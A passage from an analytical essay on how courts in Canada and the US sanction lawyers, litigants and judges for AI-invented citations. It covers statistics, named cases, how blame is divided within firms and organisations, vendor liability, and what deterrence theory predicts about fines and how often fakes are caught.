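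Better evidence on outcomes comes from Canada. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Inconsistent consequences*, collected the published Canadian rulings from February 2024 to June 2026 in which a judge or tribunal pointed out an invented citation or some other misuse of AI. There were 177, from 49 courts and tribunals, and 151 of them involved cases that do not exist. The review defines a serious sanction as a costs order, referral to a regulator, contempt proceeding, striking out of a filing or comparable step.

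| | Decisions | No sanction | Warning | Serious sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 177 | 33.9% | 46.3% | 19.8% |
| Courts | 74 | 16.2% | 45.9% | 37.8% |
| Tribunals and boards | 103 | 46.6% | 46.6% | 6.8% |
| Represented parties | 27 | not given | not given | 44.4% |
| Self-represented litigants | 150 | not given | not given | 15.3% |

These two divides may partly be the same one. If most people who appear before tribunals have no lawyer, tribunals would look lenient just because they see more self-represented people. The review does not break the figures down by forum and representation together, but its totals limit how much this can explain. They imply 35 serious sanctions, 28 of them from courts and 12 of them against represented parties, so at least 16 of the courts' 28 were against people without lawyers. However the remaining cases divide, a self-represented litigant was at least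 three times as likely to receive a serious sanction from a court as from a tribunal.

Macintosh Zheng gives two practical reasons for the gap between tribunals and courts. Tribunals have heavy caseloads, so an adjudicator may decide on the sound arguments and ignore the rest. A busy tribunal also has little reason to make a factual finding that AI produced a fake case if it can resolve the dispute without one. In addition, tribunals may have narrower powers to award costs. These factors explain the gap but do not make it fair to litigants in court.

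The amounts vary as widely as in the United States. Lawyers had to pay five of the 16 Canadian costs orders personally, for a total of $18,450. One lawyer owed $17,550 of that, which leaves $900 for the other four.

### An elite firm, two judges and a bereaved lawyer

On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent law firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. It was acting for liquidators from the British Virgin Islands who were trying to secure the assets of Prince Group, a conglomerate whose chairman US prosecutors accuse of running forced-labor scam compounds in Cambodia. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed errors and told Sullivan & Cromwell. On April 18, two days after the partner in charge learned of the problem, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) apologized to Chief Judge Martin Glenn in a letter.

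The letter admits that the motion contained AI hallucinations and lists dozens of corrections to it and to related papers, from wrong page numbers to altered quotations. One corrected citation was to a case that Glenn had handled. The firm attributed some of the errors at least partly to human slips. Its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use its AI tools, and are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion did not follow that policy, and the firm's separate citation review missed the errors.

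Glenn heard the corrected motion on April 22 and granted it the next day. His *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* discusses the merits at length but does not mention the AI errors or any penalty. In June the court recognized the foreign liquidation, and the firm was still acting for the liquidators in July, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026). Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited and Paul Pretlove* (2026) lists coverage of the apology but no headline about a sanction up to June 22. Glenn may have dealt with the errors at the hearing or in an order that attracted no attention.

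A Delaware judge fined a lawyer at the prominent firm Richards Layton & Finger $2,500 for a brief with AI errors but did not penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). The lawyer and the firm had both apologized and asked the court not to impose sanctions, as Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reported.

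Judges have made the same mistake. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, withdrew error-ridden orders. Both told Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, that their staff had used generative AI to draft them, according to the committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The orders misquoted state law, referred to people who were not in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants. Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft and a printed copy of every case it cites. Neals has banned law clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions. Grassley commended both judges for their honesty, and the committee's announcement mentions no penalty for either.

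Rule 11 covers papers that lawyers and parties present to a court, so it does not apply to a judge's own orders. India handled a similar case in much the same way. *Citing the Unseen* recounts that a tax tribunal in Bengaluru withdrew an order that cited non-existent precedents, and a higher court sent the dispute to a different bench to be decided again. Yet a fake authority in an order can do more harm than one in a brief, because an order takes effect at once, while a brief must first persuade a judge.

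Other chambers have probably made such errors without anyone noticing, because judges now use AI fairly widely. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in the courts they studied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Judges used legal AI tools more than general chatbots. The most common use was legal research, the task that produces invented citations. Judges reported using AI for it themselves (30%) and said that others in their chambers did (39.8%).

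The chambers' rules were about as patchy as those of small law firms. About a third of the judges permitted or encouraged AI use by their staff, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. Court administrators had not offered AI training to 45.5% of the judges, by the judges' own account. The response rate was only 22.3%, which could bias the results in either direction, because judges who like AI may have been keener to answer and others may have been reluctant to admit using it. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts. If the respondents are typical, more than a thousand federal judges have used AI at work.

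Two federal judges also signed unchecked drafts, which weakens the argument that any competent professional would have known better. It is still not hypocritical for a judge to sanction a lawyer, since the offence is filing AI output without checking it.

In August 2025 Magistrate Judge James Wicks in New York declined to fine Suryia Rahman, a lawyer who had cited three invented cases in a discrimination suit against a charter school. A clerk had found the cases through Google, and Rahman had reviewed the draft without checking the citations. She took full responsibility and said her husband had recently died unexpectedly at 39. Wicks found no bad faith and called the lapse isolated. He admonished her and told her to give her client a copy of his order, according to ABA Journal's *Confronted with AI hallucinations in filings, one court shows 'justifiable kindness'*.

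It is unclear how much the bereavement changed the outcome. Rahman's court follows the bad-faith standard that spared Cohen's lawyer, so she might have avoided a fine even without the bereavement. A Connecticut lawyer under the same appeals court also expressed remorse and promised to check citations better after filing two motions full of AI errors. The judge found "subjective bad faith" and imposed a $3,500 fine, according to Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors*.

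Lawyers elsewhere fared worse. A week after Wicks's order, Magistrate Judge Alison Bachus in Arizona removed Maren Bam from a Social Security case over a brief with fabricated, misleading and unsupported citations. She struck the brief and told Bam to write apologies to three judges and send the order to every judge in her other cases. Bam had relied on a contract lawyer and spot checks. She called the standard unworkable and said she would appeal. The former Gordon Rees lawyer in Alabama also described turmoil in her personal and financial life. Hawkins acknowledged this but reprimanded her and made her give the opinion to all her clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in her pending cases.

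### Which differences a rule could justify

A defensible rule would vary the penalty with how much the person should have known, what they did once they learned of the error, how much harm it caused and how likely they are to repeat it.

Treating lawyers more strictly than self-represented litigants easily passes that test. Lawyers have legal training, a licence and a client who pays them to get it right, while a self-represented litigant may never have heard that chatbots invent cases. Leniency toward self-represented litigants should shrink after a first warning, and as the public learns more about these tools.

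Prompt correction is also a good reason for leniency, and it best justifies how Sullivan & Cromwell was treated. The firm wrote to the judge within two days, reviewed its other filings and corrected the motion before he ruled on it. A solo lawyer who did the same should get the same result. But a quick confession did not save the lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*, where the partner had ignored repeated warnings. In its letter, Sullivan & Cromwell cites its training in its own favour, but that training also means that anyone who used the firm's own AI tools had been warned about this error. Firm policies may show that the organization took care, but they make the individual's lapse worse.

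Compensating the other side repairs real harm, and courts should encourage it. But if payment replaces a sanction, a firm that can pay $55,000 avoids an adverse finding that an equally remorseful solo lawyer cannot. A judge could give credit for repair in proportion to what the offender can afford.

Judges need a separate procedure, because lawyers and politicians who could fine them over an order's content could influence their decisions. But judges should not be held to a lower standard of care. Neals and Wingate apparently suffered public embarrassment and adopted new checks. If that is enough for a judge's first error, once admitted, it should often be enough for a lawyer's too, at least if the lawyer has misled nobody.

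Bereavement can reasonably reduce a penalty. A lawyer who makes one mistake in the weeks after a death is less to blame than one who never checks, and probably less likely to do it again. The Alabama lawyer's case differed in a way a rule could recognize, because her second brief repeated a fabricated quotation from the first. But this kind of mercy depends on what people are willing to tell a court, and someone who keeps an illness or a divorce off the public record may receive a larger penalty.

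Differences in forum and in opponent fail the test altogether, because neither changes what the person did wrong. A Canadian litigant who cites a fake case does the same thing before a tribunal as before a judge, and an American lawyer's carelessness is no worse in Indiana than in New York. Boies Schiller had the staff and the motive to look up Sullivan & Cromwell's citations, but an opponent without a lawyer would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

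## Who takes the blame inside a firm or organisation

Several people have usually worked on a brief that contains invented citations. A clerk or junior lawyer may draft it, and a senior lawyer signs it. If the case is in another state, a local lawyer also signs it and files it. The client may have supplied some of the material, and a company made the software. When a judge demands an explanation, these people have to account for one another's work, and the most junior usually have the least say in what the judge hears.

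### How judges divide it

Under Rule 11, judges treat a signer's duty to check a filing as nondelegable, so a lawyer can ask someone else to check it but is still responsible for the result. Judges consider what each person did mainly when setting the penalty.

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas divided the blame among five lawyers who had signed two defective briefs in a patent case. The drafter, Sandeep Seth, used ChatGPT twice, once telling it to play a judge and write an order in his client's favour. Two senior lawyers at an allied firm signed without reading either brief. Local counsel read them on the day they were due but checked no citations. An associate, Michael Doell, made small edits to Seth's draft, on the understanding that he was not to review its substance.

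Seth asked Judge Robinson to sanction only him, and she refused. She fined him $5,000 and removed him from the case. She fined the two senior lawyers $3,000 each, noting that neither had accepted responsibility, and fined local counsel too. She spared Doell because his superiors had put him in "an untenable position". The senior lawyers pointed out that their firm banned AI. The ban did not cover Seth, who worked elsewhere, and Robinson found that a ban without training, enforcement or checking was not enough.

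Judges disagree most about local counsel, who vouch for out-of-state lawyers so that those lawyers can appear in court. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third, who was local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. The local lawyer in Kansas had also received the briefs late, on the day they were due, but he paid a fine.

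In the Pennsylvania case *Lifetime Well LLC v. ibspot.com Inc*, Kearney (2026) did not fine local counsel but made him send the order to a lawyers' association as a lesson. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi was much harsher in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026), where both sides had filed fake citations. The judge fined the two local lawyers $1,000 each, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One of them had never seen the briefs, because he had let his co-counsel add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read and she had kept doing it.

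If a drafter sends a brief too late for the local lawyer to check it, that is a reason to blame the drafter more. But it doesn't seem a good reason to excuse the local lawyer for signing, because they could have refused or asked for more time.

Judges also disagree on whether the drafter or the colleague who failed to check is more to blame. Kearney cites a Wyoming judge who fined the drafter $3,000 and two supervisors $1,000 each, and a California judge who fined the drafter $3,000 and the co-counsel who signed the filing $10,000. In *Gentry v. Thompson*, in New Orleans, city lawyers cited nine fake cases against a man without a lawyer. The judge, Barbier (2026), fined the young drafter $250 and his supervisor, who had practised for about 30 years, $1,000. The supervisor had reviewed the brief but missed the fake cases, despite their unusual bullet-point formatting.

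| Order (2026) | Person who used AI | Colleagues | Local counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, January (Kearney) | Clerk: no court penalty | Senior lawyer: $4,000 | No fine; had to circulate the order |
| Kansas, February (District of Kansas) | $5,000; removed from the case | Two seniors: $3,000 each; associate: released | Fined |
| New Orleans, March (Barbier) | $250 | Supervisor: $1,000; his superior: admonished | None involved |
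| Mississippi, June (Northern District of Mississippi) | $2,500 and $3,500; both barred from the court for two years | None involved | $1,000 each; removed from the case |

Clients can also lose heavily, although most have done nothing wrong. In Mississippi, both sides lost all their lawyers and their trial date, and the plaintiff faced dismissal unless he found a new lawyer or chose to represent himself within 60 days. The judge accepted that this might cause hardship but thought the misconduct was serious enough to justify it. But in *Couvrette*, the Oregon winery case, the court found that the client herself may have helped generate the fake material with an AI tool, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026).

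### Taking all the blame

Like Seth, the Louisiana lawyer John Walker tried to protect his colleagues. In early 2026 Judge Brandon Long dismissed a suit against the city of Mandeville over a blocked development and threatened four lawyers from two firms, including Walker, with sanctions for a brief that cited non-existent cases. Walker swore that he alone was responsible. He had prepared the brief with ChatGPT and an AI product from Westlaw, and said he had not known that such tools could invent cases.

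Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu* (2026) gives the other three lawyers' accounts. Walker's colleague had been travelling without phone service and had not read the draft. At the other firm, Johanna Lambert had emailed Walker before the filing to say she could not find some of the cases, and he acknowledged her email. Her colleague Michael Riess then reviewed the final draft, and it was filed with the fake cases still in it. Their firm said it had trusted Walker's firm because the two firms had worked together for decades.

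Walker's confession seems sincere, and he was clearly the most to blame. But Lambert had already noticed the problem, and one more question from her might have stopped the filing. A judge who accepted that Walker alone was responsible would be letting the lawyers decide among themselves whom to punish. This is less troubling when a senior lawyer volunteers to take the blame than when a junior does, because a junior may be under pressure to protect the people who decide on promotions.

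### Dismissals

Courts sanction the people who sign a filing, but firms can also punish employees who worked on it without signing. The Pennsylvania case is the clearest example. Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer facing a tight deadline, gave the work to a new law clerk who had graduated in 2025. Anderson said she asked the clerk to double-check the citations and the clerk assured her that she had done so.

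The opposing side pointed out a false quotation. The same day, the firm's staff caught the clerk using AI without disclosure in two other cases. Nobody went back to check the brief, and Anderson filed a reply a week later. After the judge ordered an explanation, Anderson asked the clerk where each citation had come from and ran the answers through AI detectors, but there was no sign that Anderson had read the cases herself. She then fired the clerk and adopted a policy of immediate dismissal for AI misuse.

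Anderson listed the firing among her reasons for leniency, but Kearney counted it against her. He called it "a misallocation of responsibility", asked why she had not used the mistake to teach the clerk, and ordered her to pay the $4,000 herself rather than through her firm. If judges treat a dismissal as a remedy, firms have a reason to dismiss someone before the hearing.

If Anderson's account is right, the clerk was partly to blame, since she hid her use of AI and gave a false assurance. But the court heard about her only through her employer, and the order did not restore her job.

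In 2025 a Utah firm dismissed an unlicensed law graduate who had used ChatGPT to write a petition that a lawyer there filed without checking. The same year Goldberg Segalla, a national firm, dismissed a partner over a fake case in a filing for the Chicago Housing Authority. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer told a judge that an intern had made the errors in a filing, but he had used ChatGPT himself. His firm dismissed him, and the state later suspended his licence, partly for that lie. Two federal judges also attributed errors in their orders to staff, but took responsibility for them.

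The New Orleans case shows that a court's careful division of blame may matter little afterwards. Both lawyers resigned, according to ABA Journal's *2 government attorneys resign over use of fake AI citations*. Losing his job surely cost the drafter far more than his $250 fine, so in practice the two lawyers' penalties were probably much closer than their fines. The city's law department began writing an AI policy only after the judge's order.

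### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened. She called this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the system and the companies behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

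One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people attributed to operator error. A light on the control panel had led the operators to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected in bad weather, and the pilots had to take over with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

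The death of Elaine Herzberg is a later test of the idea. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck her as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television show on her phone. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause.

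The board also found serious failures at Uber. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked whether its drivers were paying attention.

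In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor concluded there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea explains who was prosecuted, but doesn't show that Vasquez was innocent. Her job was to watch the road, and an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. She had real control, but Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that almost never needs help, which people do badly. She was punished in criminal court for her failure, while Uber's was left to the safety board and a settlement with Herzberg's family.

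Lawyers generally have more control than Vasquez did, with hours or days rather than seconds to catch the mistake. Most signers are therefore poor examples of a moral crumple zone. Doell comes closer, since he answered for a senior lawyer's research that he had not been assigned to review.

This could change as the tools improve. A lawyer who finds five fakes in 20 citations will check the next 20 carefully, while one who has found none in a thousand will be tempted to stop checking. Better tools will produce fewer errors, but they may leave the signer in much the same position as a safety driver.

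### Should the signer answer for everything?

Anyone who signs a brief can check it first or refuse to sign. A signature also gives the court someone to hold responsible, and if signers weren't responsible, every lawyer could blame someone else. In Kansas, five lawyers signed and none checked the citations. Holding signers responsible also protects juniors, since it stopped Anderson from passing her responsibility to the clerk.

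The argument against blaming only the person who signed is that other people make many of the decisions that make errors likely. Managers set workloads and choose tools, and vendors decide how confidently to advertise the tools. If the court asks only who signed, it may never learn why the checking failed.

The history of Rule 11 supports this objection. The orders from Kansas and Pennsylvania both cite *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court held that signing is a personal duty and that judges could therefore sanction only the individual signer, not the firm. In 1993 the rule's drafters reversed the limit on sanctions, so a firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances.

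Delaware's Court of Chancery has the same rule. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) used it in July to demand sworn explanations from Richard Rollo, who had signed a defective brief, and from his firm, Richards Layton & Finger. She asked the firm to provide its AI policies and to explain how it had communicated them, what safeguards it had, and why it should not share responsibility. In November, only Rollo was fined.

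According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was running a trial of an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He was therefore not a junior left to take the blame. He had delegated the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. His role is an argument for blaming him personally, but also for blaming the firm, because it had chosen him to help manage the risk. Even if sparing the firm was right, Will's questions were valuable because they made the firm explain how it worked.

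### Claims against the makers of the tools

Rule 11 does not cover software companies, so anyone who wants them to pay has to sue. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. Graciela Dela Torre, a former claimant, had settled her case, and her lawyer had told her it could not be reopened. She then used ChatGPT to draft and file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices, according to ComplexDiscovery. Nippon says it spent about $300,000 on legal fees to respond. It accuses OpenAI of abuse of process, interference with a contract and practising law without a licence. OpenAI has called the complaint meritless.

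The obvious difficulty with Nippon's theory is that Dela Torre chose to file the papers. Stanford Law School's CodeX center treats the case as one of product liability, arguing that ChatGPT's design enabled the misuse. That argument seems more promising, because a product's maker can be liable for misuse it should have foreseen. Invented citations are also a known defect, so product liability would fit them more easily than a claim that software practises law.

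Warnings give AI makers a strong defence. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's notices that its output could be wrong. A sanctioned lawyer who sued a vendor would probably face the same argument. The warnings also make it harder for the lawyer to plead ignorance.

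Vendors can still bear some responsibility when they warn users, because they may know that many users ignore warnings. A company that advertises a legal research tool as reliable should bear more responsibility than one whose general chatbot carries a clear warning. In Mississippi, one of the lawyers used legal research software that its designer had introduced to her firm at a professional training course. The court fined her $3,500 and did not name the product in its order.

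### A test for scapegoating

Blame is fair when the person could realistically have prevented the harm, and when others who could have prevented it also have to answer in proportion to their control. Control depends on what someone knew, how much time they had and whether they could refuse. Nobody should be punished for a harm they could not realistically have prevented. Someone who could have prevented it deserves a penalty, but is also partly a scapegoat if others who could have prevented it are not held to account.

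Seth's fine in Kansas was fair, and he was not a scapegoat. He chose the tool, had time to ask for an extension and hid nothing from the judge once the errors emerged, and his colleagues paid as well. Releasing Doell was also reasonable. He could have looked up the cases, but challenging a lawyer with 30 years' experience would have been a lot to expect of him. The Pennsylvania clerk deserved some consequence for a false assurance, but she was a scapegoat until the judge held Anderson responsible too. Vasquez deserved a penalty, but in the criminal courts she was also a scapegoat for Uber.

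It also helps to ask what would happen if the organisation replaced the person and changed nothing else. If the next clerk would have the same deadline and tool, and a supervisor who still did not read the cases, firing the first clerk has not removed the cause.

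## What deterrence theory predicts when few are caught and rules are vague

Firing a clerk may still do some good if clerks elsewhere hear about it and start checking their citations, and judges hope that fining a lawyer will have the same effect. For more than half a century, economists and criminologists have studied when punishing one person deters others. Much depends on how many offenders go uncaught and whether people know what the rules require.

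### The price of not checking

Gary Becker set out the economic theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time on something else. In his view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. He meant the theory to cover tax evasion and traffic offences as well as murder.

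Economists call people risk-neutral if they care only about the average outcome. For them the theory comes down to a multiplication. If *p* is the probability of being caught, *f* the penalty and *g* the gain from breaking the rule, the penalty deters when

*p* × *f* > *g*

The following numbers are illustrative. Checking the citations in a brief takes time worth $450 and removes every fake. An unchecked brief has a 20% chance of containing a fake citation, courts catch 5% of the briefs that do, and the fine is $5,000. The expected penalty for not checking is 0.20 × 0.05 × $5,000, or $50. A lawyer who thinks only about money will skip the check and save $400 on average.

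Raising the fine to $45,000 would make checking worthwhile, since a 1% chance of losing that much costs $450 on average. That fine would be almost three times the $15,500 fine in the Oregon winery case. Keeping the $5,000 fine and catching 45% of the briefs with fakes would do the same.

A fine cannot deter a lawyer who does not know that chatbots can invent cases, as Ramirez in Indiana said he did not, because such a lawyer thinks the chance of a fake in an unchecked brief is zero, not 20%. Warning these lawyers about the tool would do more than raising the fine. Fines also deter less as the tools improve. If only 2% of unchecked briefs contained a fake, the expected penalty would be $5, and the fine would have to be $450,000 to make checking worthwhile.

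Becker did not think society should prevent every offence, because prevention also costs money. In the example, checking is worth its cost to society if a fake citation does more than $2,250 of harm on average, since 20% of that is $450. In some real cases, one side's legal bills alone come close to that figure. Rodriguez describes *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, an Oklahoma case in which a lawyer filed 11 papers containing 28 false or misleading citations. The other side spent $23,495.90 dealing with them, or about $2,140 per paper, not counting the court's time.

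When nobody notices a fake citation, the opponent spends nothing investigating it, but a judge may rely on it. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court issued an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that cited nonexistent cases. Checking citations therefore seems worth the cost in most briefs, although any estimate of the harm from undetected fakes is a guess.

The theory also contains an argument for making an example of a few people. Catching offenders costs money, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. If offenders are risk-neutral, society can save money by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. In the example, a court that caught only 1% of the fakes could deter just as well with a $225,000 fine.

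Many solo lawyers could not pay such a fine, and Becker himself noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. The fine is also selective enforcement by design, because the 1% who are caught pay a penalty based on how many others got away.

### Certainty and severity

Research on crime suggests that raising the chance of being caught deters crime more than raising the penalty does. Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013), a review of the evidence for economists, found that studies of changes in police presence consistently show a deterrent effect, while lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest one. A later book chapter by Nagin, also titled *Deterrence*, concluded more precisely that it is the certainty of being apprehended that deters, whatever follows.

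The chapter describes several tests of whether more severe punishment deters crime. In Florida, offending barely fell when people turned 18 and faced the harsher adult courts. A programme in Richmond, Virginia, threatened people with felony records with much longer federal sentences for gun crimes, and had no apparent effect. But under California's "three strikes" law, people with two strikes faced 25 years or more for a third, and their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of comparable people with one. The cost of those sentences probably still outweighed the benefit.

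The study closest to court sanctions on lawyers was a randomized trial of ways to make people pay court-ordered fines. The threat of a short jail term worked well when it was imminent and nearly certain. Nagin infers that the consequence must be unpleasant enough to matter but need not be harsh. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Nagin's work, adds that even very harsh punishment deters poorly when offenders think they are unlikely to be caught.

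The speed of punishment may also matter. In a paper on how people perceive the risk of punishment, NSI (2024) ranks speed below certainty but above severity. Nagin is more cautious, because speed is hard to measure and some people would rather get an unpleasant punishment over with. Seven months passed between Ramirez's October 2024 citation and his fine.

Nearly all this evidence concerns street crime, and lawyers may respond differently. They have more to lose than most offenders and are used to weighing distant consequences. Becker's theory implies that people who dislike risk respond more to a percentage increase in the penalty than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of being caught. By that logic, offenders who respond more to the chance of being caught must enjoy risk, which seems an odd assumption about lawyers.

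Reputation offers a simpler explanation. Nagin notes that people can lose the respect of friends and family, a job or social standing just by being arrested. These losses may far exceed the formal penalty, and they come from being caught, whatever the size of the penalty. For example, a lawyer caught by a court might lose $20,000 in business on top of the formal penalty.

| | Share of fakes caught | Fine | Lost business | Expected cost of not checking |
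|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine alone | 5% | $5,000 | $0 | $50 |
| With lost business | 5% | $5,000 | $20,000 | $250 |
| Fine doubled | 5% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $300 |
| Detection doubled | 10% | $5,000 | $20,000 | $500 |

Doubling the fine adds only $50 to the expected cost, but doubling detection adds $250 and makes the $450 check worthwhile, even for a lawyer who is indifferent to risk. Reputational loss depends on clients hearing about the sanction, so it will be larger for a lawyer whose clients read the legal press than for one whose clients come from a billboard. Judges who lower a fine because of bad publicity do not necessarily weaken deterrence, since lawyers weigh the fine and the reputational loss together.

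### What vague standards do

A lawyer who cites a case that does not exist has broken a clear rule. It is less clear how closely a lawyer must read a real case that an AI tool has summarized, or whether using a database that ranks its results with AI counts as AI use. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) examines how such doubts affect behaviour. Its formal companion paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), shows that vagueness can make people take either too little care or too much.

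In the model, people choose how careful to be before they know how much care the court will require. They may escape liability despite being careless, which is a reason to take less care. But extra care also reduces the chance of having to pay at all, which is a reason to take more care than the law intends. If people who fall short must pay for all the harm they cause, either effect can be stronger. If they pay only for the harm beyond what the law would have allowed, a slight lapse costs almost nothing, so they tend to take too little care.

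Sanctions on lawyers can deter too much, because even a minor lapse may bring a published reprimand and lost clients. A large firm might therefore ban useful AI tools that it has tested and found reliable. Under the same rule, a solo lawyer who expects never to be noticed might use tools without testing them.

Calfee and Craswell also qualify the usual advice on how large a fine should be. The standard formula divides the harm by the chance of being caught, which in the example gives $2,250 ÷ 0.05, or $45,000. It is right when the choice is simply whether to check that the cases exist. When people can choose how much care to take, they show that the best fixed fine is

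*K* = *L*′ ÷ *F*′

Here *L*′ is the harm added by a little more carelessness, and *F*′ is the resulting increase in the chance of punishment.

For instance, suppose a lawyer has confirmed that every case exists and is deciding whether to read them all. Reading them would cut the expected harm from the brief from $100 to $50 and the chance of a sanction from 0.6% to 0.1%. The right fine is $50 ÷ 0.005, or $10,000. The standard formula gives $100 ÷ 0.006, or about $16,700. Facing that fine, the lawyer would spend up to $83 worth of time to prevent $50 of harm, and clients would probably pay for that time.

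Vague law also seems to weaken compliance for psychological reasons. In *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, Feldman and Teichman (2009) gave several hundred Israeli and American students versions of a hypothetical scenario. The expected sanction was always the same, but it was uncertain either because the law was imprecise or because a clear law was imperfectly enforced. The students were less willing to comply when the law was imprecise. Perhaps vagueness makes it easier for people to believe they are not breaking the rule. Lawyers might do this more readily than students because they are trained to find favorable readings of a rule. But answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what anyone would do near a deadline. If the result holds, a clear duty to confirm that every cited case exists, like Florida's, should produce more compliance than an equally enforced but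 vague order about AI.

Unpredictable punishment and vague rules can affect people differently. The paper *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* found that vaguer law leaves people worse off when enforcers pursue the worst violations or punish them more. A summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) explains that people who comply by a wide margin gain nothing over those who barely comply, while larger violations carry higher expected penalties than small ones. But the paper also found that people are indifferent to uncertainty about sanctions that comes from legally irrelevant factors.

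The sanction a lawyer faces arguably depends partly on which judge the lawyer happens to draw. A risk-neutral lawyer would be deterred equally by a certain $5,000 fine and an even chance of $10,000 or nothing, and a risk-averse lawyer would fear the gamble more. Unequal sanctions for the same conduct are unfair, but inequality alone does not make them weak deterrents.

### When nobody knows the odds

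The 5% detection rate in the example is a guess, and real lawyers have to guess the rate too. In 1990, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman argued that this uncertainty could help deter crime. There was too much crime and too little policing to make punishment certain, so he suggested that police appear unpredictably to keep offenders unsure of the risk. People generally prefer known odds to unknown ones, so uncertainty about the chance of being caught might deter by itself.

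In *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, Barnum and Nagin (2021) tested the idea on 1,147 American drivers. The drivers watched videos of a car speeding on a highway under varying conditions, estimated the chance of a ticket, and said how sure they were. On the whole, drivers who were less sure were less inclined to speed. The effect was stronger when they thought the risk of a ticket was low than when they thought it was high.

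Earlier results on whether ambiguity deters were mixed. In a laboratory study of tax evasion, ambiguity about the chance of being caught made people more honest when that chance was around 10% and less honest when it was around 90%. Loughran and colleagues (2011) found the same reversal in data on serious adolescent offenders. But Pickett and colleagues (2016) found that the perceived chance of being caught had a significant deterrent effect and ambiguity did not.

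Barnum and Nagin explain the reversal by supposing that each person will tolerate risk up to some limit. In the example with $20,000 of lost business, a lawyer has a reason to check once the chance of detection exceeds 9%. A lawyer who is sure that courts catch 5% of fakes will not check, but one who thinks the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 15% may worry about the upper end. Where detection is already likely, the same doubt gives people hope of not being caught.

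Invented citations are probably detected so rarely at the moment that lawyers' ignorance of the rate helps deterrence. If so, publishing the true rate could make lawyers less careful. Courts that don't publish it would be relying on lawyers to overestimate the risk of being caught, and lawyers may stop doing so after filing a few dozen unchecked briefs without trouble.

### Random crackdowns

A court with little time to check citations can spread its checks across all briefs or concentrate them on a few. Suppose its clerks can check 5% of all briefs, the fine is $5,000, and lawyers who are caught lose no business. If the clerks pick briefs at random from the whole docket, every lawyer faces a 5% chance of detection, and none has a financial reason to verify citations. If the court announces that it will check 45% of the briefs in one courtroom in nine, the clerks do the same amount of work,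 but lawyers in that courtroom now break even by verifying their citations. Fake citations then fall by about a ninth, whereas random checks would not reduce them.

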